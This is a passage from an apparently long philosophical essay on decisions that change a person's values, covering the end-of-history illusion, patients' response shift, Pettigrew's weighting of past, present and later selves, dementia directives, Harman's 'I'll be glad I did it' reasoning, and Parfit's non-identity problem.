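People's memories implied about the right amount of change, but their predictions implied too little. The researchers did not make the same check for values, so the finding about values, which matters most here, relies on people's memories. They did find the same pattern in a study of 7,130 people who answered simpler questions that few are likely to get wrong, such as whether they had the same best friend as ten years before. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favorite ten years ago perform in the coming week.

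Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the researchers should have asked people for predictions and then followed them over time. Harris and Busseri later compared predicted with actual life satisfaction in a survey that followed the same American adults for two decades. Most participants were accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, disputed this, arguing that Harris and Busseri had focused on average trends rather than differences between individuals. Harris and Busseri defended their conclusion in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (2020).

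Life satisfaction is a poor test of whether people foresee changes in their standards. Someone can be as satisfied at 50 as they were at 30 because they have stopped wanting what they failed to get.

More recent work supports the original finding for personality. Silicon Canals describes a 2026 study in which 887 American adults estimated how much personality changes between the ages of 15 and 90. Their estimates were usually lower than the net change found in long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. The strength of the illusion may depend on culture, since The Psychologist reports that Haas and Omura found differences between Japanese and American participants.

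Anyone facing a big decision should probably distrust their sense that they will stay much the same, and look at what happened to people who took the same path. The heir did this when he considered his cousins. But people who choose a path may differ from those who don't. In a 2014 study, Anat Bardi and colleagues followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new surroundings early on. The clearest further shift in that direction was among the migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways. Some of the apparent effect of a big decision therefore comes from people's tendency to choose lives that suit the values they already have. Ana currently prefers to stay, so the contentment of people who were eager to leave is weaker evidence about how she would feel.

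### Patients who revise their earlier ratings

Medicine has some of the best-studied cases of people judging their own past by new standards. Suppose a patient rates her quality of life at 5 out of 10 before treatment and 6 afterwards. When researchers then ask her to rate the earlier period again, she gives it only 3. She has gained one point by her ratings at the time, but three by her present standards.

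Health researchers call this kind of change response shift. In an influential 1999 model, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz described three ways it can happen. The patient may use the scale differently because she has found out how bad fatigue can be, much as Ana might become a more generous rater. She may now care more about her family and less about her work. Or she may mean something different by "quality of life" than she did before. The change in priorities is closest to what happens to Ana, but any of the three could produce the revised rating of 3.

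A patient who revises her rating of her earlier health may not have changed her standards. She may have forgotten how she felt, or may assume she was worse before because she has since had treatment. A 2006 meta-analysis led by Schwartz found that response shifts were mostly small, so it would be a mistake to dismiss patients' ratings as products of adaptation. But even a small shift can matter when the benefit of a treatment is also small.

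### Whose ratings should health agencies use?

Many health agencies compare treatments by the number of quality-adjusted life years they provide. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health usually counts as some fraction of that. Patients often rate their condition higher than members of the public do when they imagine having it. Suppose the public rates life with a certain disability at 0.6, and people who have it rate it at 0.8. Two treatments, each with benefits lasting ten years, would then be worth:

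| | Using the public's rating | Using patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Curing the disability | 4 | 2 |
| Saving the life of someone who remains disabled | 6 | 8 |

Using patients' ratings therefore makes curing them look less worthwhile and keeping them alive look more worthwhile. An agency cannot avoid this trade-off by choosing the ratings that favor patients, because neither set favors them in both cases.

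Supporters of patients' ratings point out that patients know what the condition is like. Healthy people tend to picture the shock of losing their health and forget how much they would adapt. Supporters of the public's ratings reply that the public pays for the treatments and that anyone may need them one day. They also worry that patients rate their lives highly because they have lowered their expectations, which would be a poor reason to spend less on curing them.

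In Paul's terms, illness has often transformed the patients both epistemically and personally. Their ratings combine better knowledge with changed values, so an agency cannot get the knowledge without the values. In a 2006 study that shows how hard the two are to separate, Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people who used to have one. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. Both groups had experienced it, so experience alone cannot explain why the current patients' ratings were higher. The former patients may have misremembered, or returned to the standards of healthy people once they were healthy again.

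Most agencies that use quality-adjusted life years have patients describe their health and the public value it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence prefers patients to describe their own health on a standard questionnaire, and uses values from a sample of the public to turn the descriptions into numbers. Sweden's agency for drug subsidies instead prefers ratings by people who have the condition. Some health economists propose a compromise in which members of the public learn how patients adapt before giving their ratings. This resembles Chang's advice to consult one's present preferences after finding out how they may change. The compromise should correct the public's mistakes about what illness is like, but healthy people would still decide how much a patient's contentment counts.

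## Combining the standards of past, present and later selves

An agency that mixes patients' ratings with the public's is settling a disagreement between two groups of people. Pettigrew thinks that someone whose values will change should settle disagreements between their past, present and later selves in much the same way. On his view, a person is a group made up of their selves at different times, and the self making the choice acts for all of them. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023), he compares this self to the head of a university department where the job rotates. The head may favor their own projects a little, but should also give some weight to their colleagues'.

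He calls his method the Aggregate Utility Solution. A utility is a number for how strongly a self values an outcome, and the aggregate utility of an outcome is a weighted average across the person's past, present and later selves:

aggregate utility = α<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>

Each u is one self's utility, each α is the weight on that self, and the weights add up to 1. The person then calculates expected utility as usual, using these weighted averages instead of the present self's utilities.

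### Why the selves do not simply vote

Instead, each self could rank the options, and a rule could combine the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet three modest conditions at once: it respects unanimous preferences, no one self always dictates the result, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how the selves rank those two. Pettigrew thinks the last condition can be dropped, but his main objection is that rankings leave out how much each self cares. If present Ana prefers staying and Ana abroad prefers going, the rankings show one self on each side, but not that present Ana's preference is mild (6 against 4) and Ana abroad's is strong (8 against 3).

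Averaging the selves' expected utilities for each option would solve this problem, but it can preserve an agreement that has no sound basis. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which might be a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would enjoy the biopic (3) and hate the drama (−5), and she is 75% sure it is the biopic. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure it is the drama. Each expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going and 0 from staying home, so both want to go, but only because they disagree about which film it is. Whichever it is, their average utility from going is −1.

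Before working out what the group prefers, Pettigrew therefore deals with beliefs and utilities separately, and he averages only the utilities. All beliefs aim at the truth, so Ana can treat what she knows about her other selves' beliefs as evidence. After that, those selves have no complaint if she acts on her own beliefs. Utilities have no such shared aim, so a later self could fairly complain if Ana ignored that self's utilities.

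This argument assumes that there is usually no fact about which values are correct. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others, but finds it implausible that there is an exact truth about how much better self-direction is than conformity. That seems right for Ana's ratings but less convincing for what she owes her father, since the conservative heir's case suggested that people can discover they were wrong about morality. If so, Ana should treat an expected change in her moral views as possible evidence rather than as another rating to average.

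The method's advice can also depend on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes, a technical weakness that Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Matthias Hild. If Maura and Noni consider only "seeing *Washington*", both value it at 1 and the average favors going, but if they list the two possible films, the average favors staying at home. Pettigrew answers that the chooser should describe outcomes in enough detail to settle everything that any of the selves will ever care about. Ana cannot know all of that in advance, so she can only approximate such a description.

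### How much depends on the weights

Suppose Ana's present self has a weight of w, and the later self that her choice produces has the remaining 1 − w. Then:

going = 4w + 8(1 − w)

staying = 6w + 7(1 − w)

Staying wins only if w is greater than 1/3.

| Weight on present Ana | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |

This simplifies Pettigrew's framework, which allows for many selves, weights that differ between possible futures, and uncertainty about how the person will change. Uncertainty alone could reverse the result. If Ana thought there was an even chance that she would come to love life abroad, and that otherwise she would still rate it 4, staying would score higher whatever the weights.

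The calculation leaves out the 3 that Ana would give to staying if she moved abroad. Pettigrew evaluates each future only by how the selves in that future rate it, so a later wish to have chosen differently does not in itself count against a choice. If Ana's ratings are self-undermining, her later self rates the life she has at 3 whether she moves or stays, so giving any weight to her present self favors staying.

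Pettigrew's own main example is Aneri, who could become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conservation work at 5 and always will if she chooses it. She values police work at only 3, but the job would make her more conformist, and she would come to value it at 10. Conservation work scores higher only if her present self gets more than 5/7 of the weight. An adviser who gave present selves half the weight would therefore tell Aneri to change and Ana to stay as she is. Another who accepted the same forecasts but gave present selves a quarter of the weight would tell both to change.

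### Can different selves' ratings be compared?

These calculations assume that all the selves use the same scale. If Ana does become a more generous rater abroad, her 8 there might equal a 7 on the scale she uses at home, and staying would win at any weight w above 0. If her 8 equals a 9 on that scale, staying wins only when w is above 1/2.

Ana's choices would not reveal which scale she was using. Economists can measure how strongly someone values an outcome by finding what risks they would take to get it. They pick numbers for the person's best and worst outcomes, then look for a gamble between those two that the person likes as much as the outcome in question. But the numbers at each end are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. The philosopher R. A. Briggs pointed out in 2015 that this makes it hard to compare how strongly one person's different selves value outcomes, just as it is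 hard to compare different people.

Pettigrew rejects several standard solutions. One is to score every self's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1, but a man could then raise the score of his lemon ice cream by thinking up worse tortures. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself in each person's position, but if Paul is right about transformative experience, people cannot do this for the selves who differ from them most. Finding something that both selves value equally is not enough either. Aneri may like chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but a full description of any outcome includes her job, which she now values differently.

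Pettigrew proposes comparing differences in value instead. Aneri, now a police officer, might judge that she values a life of police work and chocolate ice cream more than she used to, and that the increase equals the gap between how much she used to value that life and the same life with vanilla. Two such equalities are enough to put her past and present values on one scale.

This is easier for her than judging the absolute strength of a desire. But before she changes, she can only guess how she would make the comparison. Afterwards, she has to remember how strong her old desires were, and response shift in patients suggests that people do this badly. People can probably tell a large gain from a small one this way, but probably not an 8 from a 7, and Ana's choice depends on a difference of that size.

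### Who should get how much weight

Pettigrew named his book after Bykvist's 2006 paper *Prudence for Changing Selves*, which he considered the closest to his own project, but Bykvist gives earlier selves much less say than Pettigrew does. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall 2024) summarises Bykvist's argument, made elsewhere, that it would be unfair to count an earlier self's wishes about a later time if they conflict with what the later self wants for that time. The argument compares this to counting one person's wishes about another person's life when the other person wants something different.

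This would seem to bring w close to 0 for Ana, so she should go. Pettigrew objects that theories that neglect the present self imply that people should always change their values if the new ones would be easier to satisfy. Such a theory could imply that Ana should move anywhere that would make her contented enough, however little she thought of the person she would become. Bykvist's argument also treats present Ana as an outsider to her later life, although she must decide whether to bring it about.

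Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly constrains the weights given to different selves, though some weights are more reasonable than others. His main guide is Parfit's idea of psychological closeness. People can reasonably care more about selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values. If every self had equal weight, the chooser would have to act on the wishes of selves who are almost strangers to her, such as herself in fifty years, and might feel alienated from her own decisions.

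Ana abroad would presumably be less close to present Ana than Ana at home would be. If Ana abroad had a weight of 0.3 and Ana at home had 0.6, with the rest going to her present self in each case, staying would win by 6.6 to 5.2. This seems a reasonable way to stop Ana from becoming whoever is easiest to please. But weighting by closeness also gives less weight to a distant later self who would suffer. A twenty-year-old smoker may have little in common with herself at seventy, but that hardly makes her lung disease matter less. She could still owe her older self the consideration she owes anyone she might harm, but then the weight would not depend on closeness.

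Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, raises another problem for closeness. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, and closeness supports this, since Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired one. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits, which seems wrong. The present-values rule went wrong in the same way when it supported the conservative heir's precaution.

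Burri notes that the theory could easily add a rule giving more weight to morally better preferences. She takes this as a sign that the theory gives little guidance by itself, because almost any sensible verdict can be expressed as some set of weights. She still recommends the book because she doubts that decision theory can do much better. Her criticism seems right, but the framework at least requires people who disagree about Ana to say whether they disagree about her forecasts, her scale or the weights.

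It may also deal too briefly with people's wishes about their own values, such as Old Person's wish not to become like New Person. Pettigrew denies that these higher-order preferences could solve the whole problem, and David Strohmaier suggested in a 2021 review that readers might want more than three pages on them.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects to weights based on closeness for a different reason. Closeness falls quickly at first, as passing thoughts and short-term memories fade, and more slowly after that. Someone who weights later selves by closeness may therefore care much more about the next minute than about an hour from now, but hardly distinguish between two moments equally far apart a year from now. As those moments approach, the person's preferences can reverse, and other people can exploit this. Pettigrew admits that his theory has a similar effect, because the present self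 keeps changing.

Pettigrew illustrates the danger with theatre tickets. Someone prefers *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* in the afternoon. They pay a little to get the *Hamilton* ticket, then pay again to swap it, and end up with a ticket they could have had for nothing. Pettigrew denies that this makes them irrational. They may never meet anyone who offers those deals, and no fixed preference would serve them better in every situation. If they had preferred *In the Heights* all day and could choose only in the morning, they would have chosen badly by the preference they actually had that morning. This is a fair reply about theatre tickets, but it is less comforting for someone who trains for one career, then another, and finishes neither.

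### The claims of past selves

Many philosophers give past selves no weight. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years earlier. Parfit longed to be a poet when he was young, but he doubted that this past desire gave him any reason to write poems once it had gone.

Parfit and James Griffin suggested a harder case. Bill has been an atheist all his life and is proud of facing death without religion. On his deathbed, he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt replied that Bill's new desire was not "ideal" and could be ignored. But Brandt ignored past desires too, which, as Pettigrew points out, leaves Bill with no values to decide by.

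Pettigrew thinks Bill's values have not changed and that he is tempted to act against them, much as someone on a diet is tempted by chocolates. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who goes to the Vatican to see the art. Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her so much that she comes to believe in God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she asks for a priest. Few people would object, because she has really changed. If this is right, Bill's case does not show that past values count. But it is not obvious how anyone at the bedside could tell whether a patient is like Bill or like Brenda, since fear can also change what people believe.

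Pettigrew's own case for giving weight to past selves rests on their sacrifices. In his example, Blandine spent years wanting to play in a band. She practised instead of seeing her friends, and studied hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became fascinated by particle physics, and now she has offers from both a band and a university. She would not have the university offer without her earlier selves' work. Pettigrew argues that a self who has justly benefited from past selves' sacrifices owes it to them to give their preferences some weight, just as a woman might owe this to a grandmother who gave up her own interests to educate her.

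Giving a past self even a modest weight could change the decision. Suppose that at twenty Ana longed to leave, rating going 9 and staying 2, and gave up her evenings to learn the language. If that past self gets a fifth of the weight, present Ana half and later Ana the rest, going scores 6.2 and staying 5.5. If the past self were left out and the other two kept the same relative weights, staying would score higher.

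But Pettigrew's account of sacrifice makes the argument hard to use. To prevent people from doing favors to create debts, he says an act is a sacrifice only if the person neither expects nor intends to get something back. Young Ana learned the language because she wanted to leave, so by this test she made an investment and is owed nothing. The same is true of Blandine if she practised to join a band. Pettigrew has to suppose that her earlier selves were only keeping her options open. The more a past self cared about a particular future, the weaker its claim becomes, which seems backwards.

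Franklin-Hall has a deeper objection to weighing past values. To value something is to hold a view about what is worthwhile, and people revise their views. Adding Blandine's old view to her new one would ignore that she has changed her mind. This is a particular difficulty for Bykvist, who thinks longer-held desires matter more. Suppose a woman wanted for decades to be kept alive no matter what, changed her mind last year, and is now permanently unconscious. Giving her earlier wish more weight because she held it longer would overrule her latest decision. Pettigrew could avoid this by giving distant selves little weight, but he would still be treating her change of mind as a disagreement among colleagues.

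### Dementia and advance directives

Dementia can remove a person's values without the person changing their mind. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian writes an advance directive, a document stating what care she wants if she can no longer decide for herself. In it, she writes that nobody should ever serve her meat. Years later, with dementia, she sees another resident's sausages and cheerfully asks for some.

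The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good, such as living up to one's ideals. People normally judge their own critical interests, and Dworkin greatly valued living by one's own convictions. He argued that when someone can no longer judge their life as a whole, carers should rely on that person's earlier view of it. By this reasoning, the vegetarian should not get the sausages. Franklin-Hall agrees that past ideals can matter but rejects Dworkin's apparent assumption that critical interests always come first. For example, a tiny gain for an old ideal would not justify prolonged pain.

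Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued that a patient's interests depend on their present mental capacities. She called it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. On this view, if the vegetarian can no longer care about her ideal, it is no longer part of her good, but eating the sausages is. Dresser also warned that people may write directives with too bleak a picture of life with dementia. That is a strong reason to distrust some refusals of treatment, but not to distrust her vegetarianism, which never depended on what she expected dementia to be like.

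The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between these in 1999. She argued that many patients who cannot assess their lives as a whole can still value things, and that carers should go by these present values for as long as patients have them. She later required only that patients be able to care about something in a sustained way. On this view, the vegetarian's old ideal does not count if she still cares about her cat.

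Franklin-Hall asks why one value should depend on another in this way. He imagines Ms. Bell, who always wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family but now enjoys giving them to neighbors. At 85 she still cares about other things, so by Jaworska's test her old wish about the heirlooms no longer counts toward her interests. If at 88 she can no longer care about anything, that wish counts again. Franklin-Hall proposes judging each value separately. If Ms. Bell could still understand why she wanted to keep the heirlooms, giving them away would show that she had changed her mind. For a patient who can no longer understand her old reasons, he quotes Dennis McKerlie: she "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". In that case Ms. Bell's old value still counts as hers, alongside her present pleasure in giving.

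When the two conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person as she was just before the illness. This earlier self sees the person she is now, sympathises with what that person enjoys, and knows that she will soon be in her position. On his view, carers should ask what this earlier self would want. He accepts that this may give some priority to her earlier outlook, but replies that only the unimpaired person could consider both. Emily Walsh objects that living with dementia may be a transformative experience, so a changed preference need not be a symptom of decline. Franklin-Hall agrees, but thinks people can sometimes reasonably tell when it is, especially when a patient has stopped caring about someone they loved.

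Pettigrew is more sympathetic to the present patient. If a person is a series of selves, none of them is the real one, and the woman who now wants sausages belongs to the series as much as the vegetarian she used to be. He thinks dementia often makes people's beliefs about consequences less reliable, but not their desires less legitimate. He concludes that carers should help patients get what they want and be very reluctant to impose other aims on them. He makes a partial exception for wills, because the earlier selves may have made sacrifices to build up the estate. He doubts that the pleasures a vegetarian gave up create a similar obligation.

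His idea of closeness is little help to the carer. The woman was close to her vegetarian selves when she wrote her directive, but she is closest to the self who wants sausages when she asks for them. The carer is not one of these selves, so she has no present self among them to favor.

Pettigrew's distinction between beliefs and desires is more useful. The woman may have forgotten that sausages come from pigs, and a carer could remind her. If she then pushed the plate away, her values would be unchanged and she would only have lacked a fact. If she shrugged and went on eating, Pettigrew would presumably let her. Franklin-Hall would want to know whether she could still understand why she had once objected to eating pigs.

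## Later gladness and people who exist because of the choice

The woman eating the sausages may well be glad that nobody enforced her directive. People often treat such gladness as a reason for a choice, and often sensibly. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. She then tries to explain why the same reasoning goes wrong in other cases.

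### The argument from later gladness

Spelled out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it, and my preference will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something later, when I will be no worse at knowing the facts or judging what is valuable, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
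4. So I should make it.

The conditions in the first step rule out easy counterexamples, such as a drug that causes people to make terrible choices and be happy with them. The second step, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires, is modeled on a principle about beliefs. If someone knows she will later believe something on evidence at least as good as her current evidence, she can treat her later self as an expert and believe it now.

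Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it, and she will not be deluded. By this argument, she should conceive now. The parents of a deaf baby could argue in the same way against a cochlear implant. They will love the deaf adult their child becomes and will not wish for someone utterly different.

Harman thinks both conclusions are false, although the later gladness is reasonable in both cases. She rejects the second step because preferences do not always aim at what is best, in the way that beliefs always aim at the truth. A woman who had a son at fourteen can know that waiting would have been better and still prefer the life with him in it, because she loves him. She did not have that reason when she made the choice, because she had no son to love yet. Pettigrew used a similar contrast between beliefs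 and values to argue that later selves' values deserve some weight. Harman's cases suggest that even a reasonable later preference may deserve none.

Her verdict on the deaf baby is much more controversial. She assumes that growing up deaf is considerably worse for the child, which many deaf advocates reject. But her argument against the second step needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving their baby deaf. The example of the fourteen-year-old does not depend on deafness.

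The girl's choice is self-confirming, because if she waits she will be glad of a different child instead. Harman agrees that this proves something is wrong with the argument, but it still allows both options to be reasonable, and she thinks conceiving at fourteen is unreasonable.

The girl also can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her more glad. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the fifth child, she would find it unbearable to think of that child not existing, but if she stopped at four, she would be only mildly pleased with her own prudence. Mary's case is a reason to be wary of comparing Ana's 8 for going with her 7 for staying, as Bykvist was inclined to do. The 8 might be higher because Ana loves the daughter she had abroad, not because her life there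 is better. Before she decides, Ana can count the fact that she would probably have a child to love as a reason to go, but it is equally a reason to stay if she would probably have a child at home too. She has no further reason to go for the sake of this particular daughter, because she does not love her yet.

Harman still thinks the reasoning is usually good. She should have worked, and would be glad she had, because finishing the paper was more important than the film. Gladness is not a reliable sign that a choice was right if it comes from love for someone, or if the person can no longer identify with who they would otherwise have been. For example, someone who joins the Army Reserves may come to admire the toughness and respect for authority they learned there. The same could be true of Ana if living abroad teaches her to value independence.

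On Harman's view, a choice has to be judged by what the chooser had reason to care about at the time. This differs from Hansson's present-values rule, because people do not always care about what they should. A girl who thought a child's start in life was unimportant would satisfy Hansson's rule if she conceived at fourteen, but Harman would still say she should have waited.

### Asking people who are glad

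In her 2015 paper, Harman argues that people deciding whether to have a child can still learn from parents, even if gladness is a poor guide in these cases, because they can find out what a parent's verdict is based on. If the main reason is that otherwise Tommy would not exist, the verdict is evidence only that the parent loves Tommy. A more useful parent admits that being glad proves nothing, then compares what they gained, what they lost and what their life would probably have been like without children. Ana could question emigrants in the same way.

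This is good advice, but the useful parent may be hard to find. In *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, Golub writes that he believes his life would have been better if his parents had moved from Romania to France when he was a child, but that he is glad he had his actual life. He explains his gladness by his attachment to particular people and projects, and to the life story that made him who he is. He can separate the two judgments, but he is a philosopher writing about this problem. Many people would probably infer from being glad they stayed that staying was better.

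Golub also observes that this kind of attachment usually strengthens as time passes after the turning point. If so, a later verdict may not be more reliable. People who emigrated last year may not know how things will turn out, while those who left thirty years ago know a great deal but have built their lives around the move.

There are other explanations for such gladness. Kieran Setiya's *Retrospection* (2016) argues that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to knowing only that such reasons exist. People know the good things in their actual lives in detail, but know only in general terms that another life would have had more of them. Golub answers that he would still be glad if he knew everything about his possible life in France. A skeptic might attribute this gladness to status quo bias. Which explanation is right hardly matters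 to someone seeking advice, since on any of them a person can be glad of the worse option.

### Wrong, but no longer blameworthy

Harman denies that later gladness can make a wrong choice right. Salow, in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, agrees, but thinks later gladness can change how people should feel about the choice. In his main example, a couple can adopt either Alfred or Bob. If nobody adopts them, Alfred will go to competent foster parents and have a reasonably satisfying life, but Bob will almost certainly grow up miserable and isolated. The couple choose Alfred because he has a cute smile, which is clearly not a good enough reason. Years later they love him and are very glad they chose him.

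Salow has the couple judge their choice by the values they have since acquired, but using only the information they had at the time. Ana has to review her move the same way. If later information counted, a lucky outcome could excuse almost any choice. Salow imagines a Gauguin who takes his family's savings to Las Vegas, bets everything on a single number at roulette and wins. This Gauguin is glad he did it only because he knows he won, so he should still feel remorse.

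Salow thinks that the couple should not, and he supports this with a case. Omar has a small boat and can reach only one of two islands in time to save the people on it. Three children are on one, and an acquaintance's daughter is on the other. Omar ought to save the three, but he saves the daughter because he can picture her. Her father can admit that Omar did wrong, but it would be strange for him to blame Omar for doing what he himself would rightly have done in Omar's place. Salow concludes that people are in no position to blame an action that their own special attachments support, given what the agent knew. The adoptive parents now stand in the same relation to their younger selves as the father does to Omar. Salow adds, more tentatively, that blame calls for remorse, so if the couple should not feel remorse, other people should not blame them.

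It is hard to tell this to Bob. Salow considers whether victims may blame the couple even if bystanders may not, but he leans toward thinking that Bob may be upset, and perhaps even demand compensation, without being justified in blaming them. That seems too generous to the couple. They cannot wish that they had left Alfred behind, but they can be ashamed, without betraying him, that they let a smile outweigh Bob's whole future. Salow mentions that blaming someone's motive may differ from blaming the action. If so, his argument rules out less blame of the couple than it first appears to.

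In his view, the values that applied to the couple when they chose determine whether they acted wrongly, and their later values determine whether they should feel remorse. He counts only later values that have a genuine claim on the person. Loving a son qualifies, but coming to see bribes as harmless does not excuse a police officer from remorse.

### Loving a life and deploring what led to it

Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his 2013 book, asks how much of the past this sort of gladness must include. He defines all-in regret as a preference that something had gone otherwise, strong enough that the person would change it if they could. Affirmation is the opposite, and nobody can hold both attitudes toward the same thing at once. A young mother who loves her daughter affirms the daughter's existence, which commits her to affirming whatever was necessary for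 it, starting with her own decision to conceive.

People can be glad about something without being glad about what led to it. Wallace says he could celebrate the firefighter who rescued his children and still deeply regret having carelessly started the fire. He would much prefer that there had been no fire and no rescue. The mother does not similarly prefer that there had been no pregnancy and no daughter.

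Like Harman, Wallace denies that being unable to regret a decision justifies it. If a friend breaks a promise to drive someone to the airport and the plane then crashes, that person cannot regret missing the flight, but the friend should still have kept the promise. Whether a decision was justified depends on the reasons people had at the time, and what they later come to love affects only whether they can wish it undone. That effect is limited when other people still have a complaint. Wallace thinks that Gauguin should be deeply torn about leaving his family, because their claims on him did not lapse when he succeeded as a painter. The young mother need not be torn, since the person she wronged is her daughter, who is glad to be alive.

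The problem is that affirmation extends beyond personal decisions. Someone's great-grandparents may have met in a refugee camp during a pointless war, so anyone who loves that person seems committed to affirming the war. Wallace accepts this and concludes that love may commit people to affirming atrocities that nobody could think worthy of affirmation. He calls his position a modest form of nihilism.

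In a 2014 review of Wallace's *The View from Here* for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that affirmation should have something like a statute of limitations. He suggested that people can take most of the past as given and limit their regrets and affirmations to what came after. In *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016), Wallace concedes that someone could coherently love a person without taking any view of what led to their existence, but he doubts that people actually love that way.

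This concession makes his conclusion much less alarming. A woman may be unable to wish that the war had never happened, because without it her family would not exist. She can still judge that anyone who could have prevented it should have done so, and that judgment does not depend on whether she could have brought herself to prevent it.

### Reviewers who owe their existence to the decision

The young mother's child can also look back on her choice, though he did not make it and would not exist without it. Parfit (1984) presents this case in *The Non-Identity Problem*. He points out that if someone's parents had not conceived them within a month of the time they did, that person would never have existed, because a different egg or sperm would have produced someone else. If the mother had waited, she would have given a better start in life to another child. Her actual child has a bad start,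 but his life is worth living, so her decision was not worse for him.

Most people still think that she should have waited, and Parfit agrees. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining why, when her decision was worse for no particular child. Saying that waiting would have been better for "her child" does not explain it, because the phrase would refer to a different child if she had waited. Parfit compares this to praising a general for always being on the winning side when he does it by changing sides whenever he is about to lose.

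He also describes a British politician who welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. A middle-aged man whose mother was fourteen when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times*. He conceded that his childhood had been difficult but said he was glad to be alive. He was outraged because he took the politician to mean that things would have gone better without him. Parfit thinks the politician did imply this, and was right. He doubts that the objection to the mother's choice can be that she violated her son's right to a good start, because the son could waive that right.

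Parfit instead proposes a principle he calls Q: if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. The man could accept Q without wishing that his mother had waited, just as Harman's mother can accept that waiting would have been better.

His letter is sincere, but it is weak evidence about his mother's decision, because that decision determined who would exist to write it. If she had waited, a different man might have had an easier childhood and been just as glad to be alive. As long as the resulting lives are worth living, almost any decision of this kind will produce people who are glad it was made.

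The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave a more extreme example, in which a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. The child's life is hard but still worth living, and without the contract this child would almost certainly never have existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin accepts that choices like these are not wrong. He thinks people condemn them out of habit, because a low quality of life usually means that someone has been made worse off. The entry replies that philosophers who clearly distinguish a low quality of life from being made worse off still condemn such choices. That seems right about the slave contract, where it is hard to believe that the outrage comes from confusing the two.

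Parfit uses an example to test whether it matters that a choice leaves nobody worse off. Two medical programs would each prevent 1,000 children a year from being born with a certain handicap, but there is money for only one. The first would treat women during pregnancy, so the same children would be born without the handicap. The second would advise women to delay conception by two months, so different children would be born. Cancelling the first program would fail children who could have been cured, while cancelling the second would leave no child worse off, because the children born with the handicap would otherwise never have existed. Parfit judges the programs equally worthwhile, because the same number of people would live with the handicap whichever one is cancelled.

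Parfit did not find a complete principle to support these judgments. Q does not apply when the number of people also changes. The obvious extension is to prefer the outcome with the most total well-being, but then a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this conclusion repugnant. Q still covers the young mother's case well enough. It bases the verdict on how well different possible people would live, rather than on the judgment of the people her decision brought into existence.

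### What is wrong with plastic trees?

Governments make decisions of this kind too. In a case Parfit calls Depletion, a community uses up its resources, and people live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. The policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so eventually everyone alive owes their existence to it. In *Persons in Prospect*, David Velleman pictures such people commuting on foot and reading by candlelight, and having to admit that nobody could have saved the resources for them. Parfit thinks they would not regret the policy if they knew the facts, but that some of them might not be willing to waive their rights.

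These people at least know what it is to go without, but a policy might also change what people want so that they do not feel deprived. In 1973, Martin Krieger asked in *Science* what was wrong with plastic trees, and guessed very little. He argued that people learn which landscapes to value as natural, so they could learn to enjoy artificial ones.

Suppose a town decides to cut down an ancient wood and put up plastic trees, and someone objects that it is destroying something precious. The town's children grow up liking trees that never drop their leaves, and find real woods damp and untidy. To avoid the non-identity problem, the example includes only children already born when the town decides. Does their later contentment answer the objection?

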